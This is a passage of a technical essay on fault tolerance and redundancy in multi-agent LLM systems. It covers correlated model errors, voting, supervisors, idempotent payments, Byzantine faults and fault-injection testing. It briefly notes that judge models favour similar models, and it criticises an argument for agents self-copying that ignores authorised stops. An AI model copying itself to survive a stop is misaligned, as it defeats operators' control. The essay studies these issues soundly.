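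Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often agents agree on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people choose them too. But matching wrong answers can win a vote whatever the reason they match.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions just because both are usually right, so their measure removes this expected agreement:

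κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means the models agree only as much as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 means they agree completely. The paper's version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

These results apply to checking as well as voting. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions. A verifier that shares a misconception with the agent it checks will probably approve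 the mistake.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in the study missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, there would have been essentially no such questions, even if each model had been wrong 70% of the time. Some of the 160 may have faulty answer keys, but Eckhardt and Lee's account would predict this pattern.

Newer models still fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to shared errors, though including weaker models must also have reduced it. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but partly by luck, since 15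 guesses at a multiple-choice question will often include the right answer.

### Coding agents repeat the 1986 experiment

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents worked from the original missile specification. Combinations of five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 versions, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 that would be expected if the versions failed independently.

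Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three. That isn't always the smallest circle containing the points, and it can be enormous if they are nearly in a line. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but this one looks more like a gap in geometric knowledge, much like the mistakes of 1986.

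They also tried all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one version to 131 for a vote of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. They call this the strongest evidence to date for N-version programming with coding agents.

The averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting. One bad version, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all single-version failures, and without it the single-version average is about 173. The groups that failed at all failed about 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times. Voting therefore gave excellent protection against a single bad program but almost none when two members of the group had the common fault.

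### Agents with the same habits

Agents that share a model can make the same choices even when there is no right answer. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents asked to write fiction on any subject repeatedly came up with the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to make something impressive, over half of the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those on similar projects still ran into similar failures.

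Two agents that use the same branch name may overwrite each other's work, although neither choice is a mistake on its own. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A redundant copy would have made this worse by adding requests, so the usual calculation, in which a copy is useless at worst, doesn't cover such cases.

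Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all run on Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. Backup copies of an agent have nearly the same context by design, so they are the least likely to benefit from that variety.

### Three models reading chemical hazards

Tunctürk and colleagues measured the effect of redundancy in a real pipeline that reports a chemical's official hazard statements, which are standard codes for warnings such as "highly flammable". One agent finds the chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the codes from the images. The researchers used three versions of only the third agent, each with a different model, and kept each code that at least two of them reported.

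The researchers gave every model saved pages for nine substances, ten times each, for a total of 270 calls. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the agency's full list of codes. Three calls to Gemini failed because of server errors, so the single-agent results exclude them.

| Reader | Failures, substances with one statement | Failures, substances with several | Estimated failure rate in use |
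|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.1–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures. The exception involved acetone. One of Gemini's calls was lost to a server error, so the two remaining agents had to agree, but one of them omitted a code through an ordinary reading mistake. The vote would still have given the right answer if only one of these errors had occurred.

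The vote did well compared with Gemini or Qwen, but GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, so a builder who already knew it was the best model would have gained nothing by adding the other two. The vote is more useful to someone who doesn't know which model to trust, since picking one at random would have meant a failure rate of about 18% on the harder substances.

The effective sample is smaller than 270 because repeating a call mostly gave the same result. Qwen failed every time on three of the seven harder substances, and all seven of Gemini's failures were on a different substance. If the failing substances had been random, there was a 3 in 7 chance that Gemini's would have been one of Qwen's, and the vote would then have failed about seven times instead of once. When the researchers counted substances instead of calls, the ranges for the vote and for GPT-5-mini overlapped too much to tell which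 did better.

They also used the agents' separate results to estimate the vote's failure rate under different assumptions. The estimate was 3.6–6.2% with an almost perfect voter. With a voter that fails 5% of the time, it rose to 8.3–10.8%, about the same as Gemini alone, and at 10% the vote was worse than Gemini. Changing the fraction of failures that were shared from none to all raised the upper estimate only from 6.1% to 7.1%.

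This isn't reassuring about shared failures in general, because the calculation defines the shared cause as a fraction of the best agent's failures, and GPT-5-mini almost never failed. It leaves out any cause that makes Gemini and Qwen fail but not GPT-5-mini, even though those two failures would be enough to lose the vote.

### How often each kind of input occurs

The last column of the table depends on an *operational profile*, which states how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of requests would concern substances with one hazard statement and 80% substances with several. They then weighted the failure rate θ for each kind of input k by its share p:

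θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂

On the raw counts, Gemini fails 0% of the time on the first kind and 10.1% on the second, or 8.1% overall. If the shares of the two kinds were reversed, it would fail only 2% of the time. A benchmark average also depends on the benchmark's mix of questions, and there is little reason to expect users to send the same mix. A benchmark with too few hard inputs also makes redundancy look better than it is, because agents fail together mostly on hard inputs.

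Knight and Leveson had drawn their million inputs from a profile that people at Boeing considered realistic. Tunctürk and colleagues simply declared theirs, but they also describe how to estimate one from a log. If m of M logged requests are of one kind, its true share is taken to lie between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s sets how cautious the estimate is. With s = 2, a log in which 8 of 10 requests are hard gives a range of 67–83%, and 80 of 100 gives 78–80%.

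Their two categories would be awkward to use in practice, because sorting a request requires knowing how many hazard statements the substance has, which is what the agent is supposed to find out. They suggest that a team would instead need to sort by something it can see in advance, such as the size of the molecule.

### Different models, prompts, tools and evidence

Using different models is the obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might hope. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 65% of pairs of versions from the same agent tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools and 55% of pairs in different programming languages. These figures cover only pairs in which both versions failed at least once. In the study by Kim, Garg and colleagues, sharing a developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only two to seven percentage points,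 so most of the agreement was also present between models from different developers.

Changing the prompt seems to help even less. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite earlier work in which different prompts and more random word choice did little to vary a single model's output. Different prompts are still useful when one prompt contains a mistake. If an orchestrator sends every agent an instruction that names the wrong year, they will all search the wrong year.

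Separate tools and services protect mainly against outages and faulty tools. When Gemini's server failed during the hazard study, the other two models still answered, but three agents on that server might all have failed. A shared tool can also cause subtler failures. Every program in the missile experiments had to use the same function to compare numbers. In the newer experiment, some programs failed because a correct way of testing an angle gave slightly different results when combined with that function.

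Giving agents separate evidence addresses a cause of shared failure that no choice of model can. If the first agent in the hazard pipeline finds the page for the wrong substance, three excellent readers will agree on the wrong codes. Running three searches would help more, particularly if they used different sources. Independent sources would also allow a cross-check, like the overlapping reports of Anthropic's scouts. The paper on Colombian law likewise concludes that improvement requires better models or grounding answers in documents. Different sources can still share an origin, as when five news sites copy one agency report.

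Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by looking for ways redundant parts could fail together and changing the design to remove them. For agents, this would mean collecting the cases where all of them failed and finding out why. If the cause is an ambiguous instruction, rewriting it may prevent more of these failures than adding another model.

### When a weak model costs more than it adds

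A team that wants diversity may have to accept a worse model to get it. Suppose the best of three agents fails with probability a and the others with probabilities b and c, all independently. The vote differs from the best agent only when both of the others disagree with it. This helps if the best agent is wrong and they are right, and hurts if it is right and they are both wrong. Voting therefore beats the best agent only if

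a(1 − b)(1 − c) > (1 − a)bc

Gemini failed on 10.1% of the harder calls and Qwen on 42.9%. If failures were independent, adding these two models to a third would reduce failures only if the third model alone failed more than about 7.8% of the time. The third model, GPT-5-mini, failed on none of its 70 calls.

Adding a weak model to a vote can also make the vote less reliable than adding another copy would. If a model fails 10% of the time and 30% of its failures are shared by all copies, a vote among three copies fails 4.4% of the time. Suppose three fully independent models replace the copies, and two of them fail 10% of the time and the third 40%. The vote then fails 8.2% of the time. The third model would have to fail less than about 19% of the time for the replacement to reduce failures.

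Replacing only one of the three copies doesn't help, even if the new model is just as good. The two remaining copies still fail together and outvote it, and the failure rate rises slightly, to 4.8%.

Unlike an agent that votes, a backup matters only when the original has failed. In the task worth 100, with 15 points of shared failures, an exact copy added 4.7. Suppose a different model shares only 5 points of failures with the original, and its other failures are independent. As a backup, it would add about as much even if it failed 70% of the time, provided the original's failures can be detected. That is easy when the original stops with an error. But if it confidently returns a wrong answer, someone has to choose between the two answers, and it is hard to trust a backup that is usually wrong.

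## Crashed and faulty agents: recovery, structure and fault-injection tests

The number of spare agents a system needs depends on how its agents fail. A crashed agent stops sending messages, so one spare can replace it. An agent that returns a wrong but plausible answer still votes, so at least two agents with the right answer are needed to outvote it. The worst case is an agent that sends false messages to other agents, or tells different agents different things. Engineers call this a *Byzantine fault*, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

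| What up to f agents may do | How the system gets its result | Minimum number of agents | If f = 1 | If f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Any finished result will do | f + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Give the same wrong answer | A reliable program counts votes | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Send false or conflicting messages | The agents have to agree among themselves | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |

In their proposal for business tasks, Patel and colleagues treat a model's mistakes as crashes, and standard agreement protocols need 2f + 1 machines to tolerate f crashes. Although a wrong answer isn't a crash, the number still suits their system because one program collects the answers, so the agents don't have to reach agreement among themselves.

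### Supervisors and restarts

A crashed agent often needs only a restart. In his 2003 doctoral thesis, Joe Armstrong, one of the designers of the programming language Erlang, explained how to organise restarts. Ericsson had developed Erlang for telephone exchanges, which have to keep running for years. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that share no memory, so a crash in one can't damage another's data. A process that meets an unexpected error stops, and a *supervisor*, a separate process that watches it, restarts it.

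Supervisors form a tree. If several processes depend on one another, their supervisor can restart the whole group. It also has a restart limit, such as three in a minute. If restarts exceed that limit, it shuts down its group and itself, and the supervisor above has to handle the failure.

Restarts are limited because they only fix temporary faults. If a document crashes every agent that opens it, restarting the agent again won't help.

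Erlang's standard supervisor can also restart a process that crashed but leave off one that shut down in an orderly way. The argument for self-copying omits this distinction between an outage and an authorised stop.

An Erlang process restarts from a clean state, but a language-model agent that resumes from a full log also rereads any text that caused its predecessor's errors, so the supervisor may have to return to an earlier checkpoint or switch to another model. The AWS guide *AGENTREL05-BP01 Design modular, fault-tolerant agentic reasoning components* recommends splitting an agent's work into stages, such as finding information, calling the model and choosing an action, and giving each stage its own fallback. If a stage's error rate passes a threshold, the platform immediately switches to the fallback.

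A fallback keeps the agent working at lower quality, which can be harder to notice than a crash. AWS advises logging which model and search method produced each answer, so that people can identify the worse answers later.

Restarts like these require no judgement, so the supervisor can be a plain program. It provides the restart service that made creating a copy wasteful in the example of the task worth 100.

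### A payment without a report

Suppose an orchestrator tells a sub-agent to pay a supplier £2,000. The sub-agent sends the payment and crashes before it reports. Having received no report, the orchestrator can't tell whether the sub-agent crashed after paying, crashed before paying, or is still running slowly.

When a sub-agent crashes while handling an invoice, the orchestrator risks paying the supplier twice if it starts a replacement and not at all if it doesn't. Suppose sub-agents crash on 2% of 10,000 invoices, half the time just before paying and half just after. Always retrying then leads to about 100 double payments, and never retrying leaves about 100 invoices unpaid. A more reliable supervisor wouldn't help without information on whether each payment went through.

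The usual solution is to make the action *idempotent*, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once:

1. Before it starts the sub-agent, the orchestrator saves a unique key for the payment, such as "invoice 4417".
2. The sub-agent sends the key with the payment request.
3. The payment service makes the payment and stores the key with the result, in a single step that either happens completely or not at all.
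4. The sub-agent crashes, and its replacement sends the same request with the same key.
5. The service recognises the key and returns the stored result without paying again.

The key has to belong to the task, because a replacement agent that creates its own key will pay a second time. A language model may also enter a different amount on the second attempt, so the service should reject a key it has already seen if the amount has changed. If the service doesn't support keys, the replacement can first check whether the invoice has been paid. This is less safe, because the original agent may be slow rather than crashed and may pay just after the check. Letting the original's access expire before the replacement starts, as with a lease, removes most of that risk.

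Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a protection of this kind in *When Messages Go Wrong*. Resending lost requests and suppressing duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% in tests where messages went missing or arrived twice.

### Why two honest agents can't outvote one liar

An honest majority is not always enough to deal with false messages. Suppose a coordinator tells workers A and B whether to publish a software update, and one of the three may be faulty. A receives "publish" from the coordinator, but B reports that the coordinator told it to wait. Either the coordinator sent conflicting orders or B is misreporting its order. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell which of the two is faulty.

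If B is the liar, A has to publish, because honest workers must follow an honest coordinator. Since A can't tell the cases apart, it has to publish in both. By the same reasoning, B has to wait if it is honest. So if the coordinator is the liar, the two honest workers do opposite things.

With a third worker, each worker has the coordinator's order and reports from the other two workers, and can follow the majority. If one worker lies, each honest worker has two true versions and one false one. If the coordinator lies, all three workers report truthfully, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same decision.

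Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that tolerating f faulty participants requires at least 3f + 1 participants in total. Anand and Pappas note in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) that exact agreement also takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages. The 3f + 1 minimum no longer applies if participants sign their messages in a way nobody can forge. B could then expose the coordinator by showing A the coordinator's signed order to wait.

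### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

By this rule, seven agents can tolerate two faulty ones. But *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports groups of seven language-model agents that reached right answers when six were "malicious".

In these experiments, a "malicious" agent was one that ran on a weaker model. In the first trials, six agents used GPT-3.5-turbo and one used GPT-4o-mini. The prompts told all seven to be helpful, and none told an agent to lie or to say different things to different agents. The researchers used only ten questions per subject, which they picked because the stronger model usually got them right and the weaker one usually got them wrong.

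Even so, in the school mathematics test where all seven agents could talk to one another, 63% of their individual answers were right before any discussion. If the stronger agent was always right, the "malicious" ones were right about 57% of the time. The group's final answer was right on nine of the ten questions.

In a later, harder trial, all six weaker agents started with the wrong answer every time, and the group still always chose the right one. The system picked the answer with the highest average confidence, as measured by a small program that read the models' internal activity. Zheng and colleagues had trained that program on answers marked right or wrong, and it could tell them apart 84–95% of the time, so in effect the group had a checker. When agents instead stated how confident they were, groups were right on only 20–40% of the questions about safe and unsafe requests.

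None of this contradicts the theorem, which covers participants that can only compare what others tell them. If agents can check an answer, a single right one among seven may be enough, because a good test can identify it even when most of the others agree on a wrong one. The theorem also allows for the worst possible behaviour, and a weak model attempting the task behaves far better than that.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) retested the stated-confidence method in groups of seven agents. Four were strong, two were weak, and one deliberately gave false answers and claimed complete certainty. With all seven connected, the group correctly answered 43% of 100 mathematics problems and 17% of 30 commonsense questions.

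In Lee and colleagues' own method, each agent scores the answers it receives, ignores up to three of the worst and revises its own. Three faulty agents out of seven is again above the theorem's limit, and the agents could again judge the answers. Groups using the method were right 80% and 83% of the time, but the strong agents had been right 81% and 83% of the time before any discussion. The method protected the group from the liar but did not make it more accurate than one strong agent, and it takes 49 model calls with three rounds of discussion.

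### Agents that can only agree

Sometimes agents have to agree on something that has no right answer to check, such as a shared file name or who goes first. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number from 0 to 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to agree on any one of the starting numbers.

Across 600 runs with no faulty agent, the groups succeeded 41.6% of the time. Most failures were timeouts. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%, but mentioning that faulty agents might be present lowered the larger model's success from 75.4% to 59.1%. Honest agents could have agreed in one round by using the rule "everyone takes the lowest number".

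Anand and Pappas added adversaries to a similar game with 15 honest agents. With two adversaries, well within the theorem's limit, the honest agents agreed in between zero and eight of ten trials, depending on how random the model's word choice was. When a program removed the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them, the honest agents agreed in all ten trials. With no adversaries, the same kind of filter raised agreement from six trials in ten to all ten.

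The adversaries always pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes, so a subtler adversary might get past it. Both studies also used small models, and larger ones would probably do better. Still, the theorem guarantees only that a working procedure exists, and a group of agents may not find it. It is safer to put the procedure in ordinary software and have the agents supply the proposals.

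### When messages between agents go wrong

Zhou and colleagues studied what happens when agents work but communication between them fails. They used 100 tasks from five domains: online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. A program intercepted messages between agents and dropped, delayed, shortened or altered them, or resent old ones. They also ran the same tasks without faults for comparison.

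They compared three structures, each with three models. In the *sequential* one, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes through a verifier to a final decision-maker. In the *hierarchical* one, a supervisor instructs the worker and judges the result itself. The *flat* one is the sequential chain plus a branch that takes the worker's evidence straight to the decision-maker.

Under faults, the flat structure completed 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential structure and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. In 1,408 matched cases, switching to the flat structure rescued 19.3–27.0% of failed runs. Switching models rescued 0.2–4.5%, as expected, because even a better model can't use evidence it doesn't receive.

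The comparison of 53% with 3% depends heavily on where the researchers put the faults, so it doesn't show that flat teams are generally more reliable. The extra branch copies the evidence before it reaches the interceptor, so the flat structure has two components in parallel at one point where the others have one. The flat structure gained about 66 percentage points when messages disappeared at that point, but less than one when they disappeared earlier. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment occurred at that point.

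Another chance to get the information can work as well as another path. In website administration, the worker looks things up repeatedly. In 82 of 110 matched runs where one result went missing, the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of those 82 runs succeeded. The 28 runs where it didn't receive another table all failed.

In 2024, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues found a different ranking when they made individual agents produce errors. The structure that lost the least accuracy was a hierarchy in which one agent oversaw two others that also talked to each other, so several agents could catch a mistake. In Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy, by contrast, the supervisor depends on one report from one worker. The number of independent routes for information or corrections seems to matter more than whether a structure is flat or hierarchical.

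### Failures that nobody notices

In Zhou and colleagues' study, about one in five failures with complete records were silent, meaning the work carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. Failures were never silent when the message at the final handoff was missing entirely, but 76.2% were silent when only part of its content was missing. The flat structure removed many visible failures but hardly any silent ones, so the silent share of failures rose from under a fifth to about half.

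The remedies also differed. In a smaller test with 106 failures, resending requests without duplicates rescued 68%, and checking and refetching the evidence rescued the other 32%, with no overlap. Refetching worked in all 18 sequential runs when only the first delivery was corrupt, but in none when the fault also affected the new delivery.

Tools can produce the same kind of silent fault. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a test bench that alters what tools return to an agent. On average, five agent setups passed about 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about 48% of those in which it returned bad data. Each setup had only ten tests per type of fault.

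Many failures occur without a broken message or tool. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 types of failure from more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. Patel and colleagues summarise these types in three groups: flaws in the system's design, such as sending a task to the wrong agent; breakdowns between agents, such as conflicting objectives; and inadequate checking of results. Breakdowns between agents can't happen in a single-agent system, so adding agents for reliability also adds ways to fail. However, the 2025 taxonomy can't show how often each type of failure occurs with today's models.

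### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Redundancy also has to do better than other uses of the same tokens. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for such comparisons. Showing that communication between agents helps requires the team to beat non-communicating agents that use at least as many resources. Showing that it doesn't help requires a baseline that does at least as well as the team while using no more resources.

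He applied this to nine published studies. In 123 comparisons a team beat one attempt by one agent, but in 53 of those the team no longer won when the single agent could make several attempts and combine them, usually by a vote. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points below baselines that used several attempts or matched resources. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and he warns that they are not a random sample.

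In one of the nine, by Choi and colleagues, whether debate appears to help depends on the baseline. A five-agent debate was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt and 74.7% for a vote on the five agents' answers before the debate.

The fair number of single attempts is larger than the number of agents, because each agent answers several times and also reads the others' messages. For K agents and T rounds, it is

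k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the answer takes up. Five agents debating for three rounds write 15 answers and read 40. If r is 0.2, that equals 23 attempts.

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test on a small model, such a debate used as many tokens as about 22 attempts and was right 56.7% of the time. A vote of 16 attempts used fewer tokens and was right 58.1% of the time, though a gap this small could be chance. More worryingly, the debaters all ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts, so debate often removed the split vote that would have warned an orchestrator.

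*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that combine several facts, giving the agent and each team the same number of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team 38.0%. With only 100, too few for useful reasoning, teams that used debate scored 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. Tran and Kiela argue that messages derived from a context can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. A team can therefore match the single agent only if the team does more computation or the single agent uses its context badly, for instance because the context is long or cluttered. This fits Anthropic's advice to use sub-agents to protect context.

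In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. They used the same number of model calls to improve the single agent's prompts as the team's. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The team used 1.8 times as many calls per task as the single agent. All the team's agents ran on one small model, which may have been too weak to play distinct roles.

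These comparisons measure average accuracy when there are no faults. Zhou and colleagues introduced faults, but they compared teams only with other teams. None of these studies tests whether a redundant team survives faults better than a single agent with the same budget.

### A fair test of redundancy

Parts of such a test already exist. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs with injected faults, a practice it traces to Netflix engineers who deliberately caused failures in their own running systems. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can disturb messages between agents, model calls and tool calls, and that keeps matching records of normal and faulty runs. A full test would need at least the following:

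1. **A strong single agent.** It should have as many tokens as the team and be free to spend them on retries, votes and checks. It should also have a supervisor and a saved log.
2. **Equal fault rates per message or call.** If 1% of messages go missing, a team that sends 40 loses at least one in 33% of runs, while an agent that makes five tool calls does so in 5%. Injecting one fault into every run would hide this disadvantage of teams.
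3. **A realistic mix of faults.** The proportions should come from logs of real use, like an operational profile, and include crashes just after an action and messages with missing content.
4. **Proof that each fault arrived.** Zhou and colleagues excluded 318 runs that ended before the planned fault could strike. *SSCBench* (2026), which covers 1,191 faulted runs, adds that researchers can blame an agent for ignoring contrary evidence only if the evidence was visible before the agent first used the false fact.
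5. **Enough repetitions.** Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 independent runs without a failure.
6. **Worst cases as well as averages.** The results should list silent failures and repeated actions separately, because a double payment may do more harm than an unfinished task.

Averages can be misleading here because the effect of each fault varies widely by task. With the flat structure, altered messages ruined 3.1% of software-repair runs and 99.6% of shopping runs. Messages with missing content ruined all of the software-repair runs and 53% of the shopping runs.
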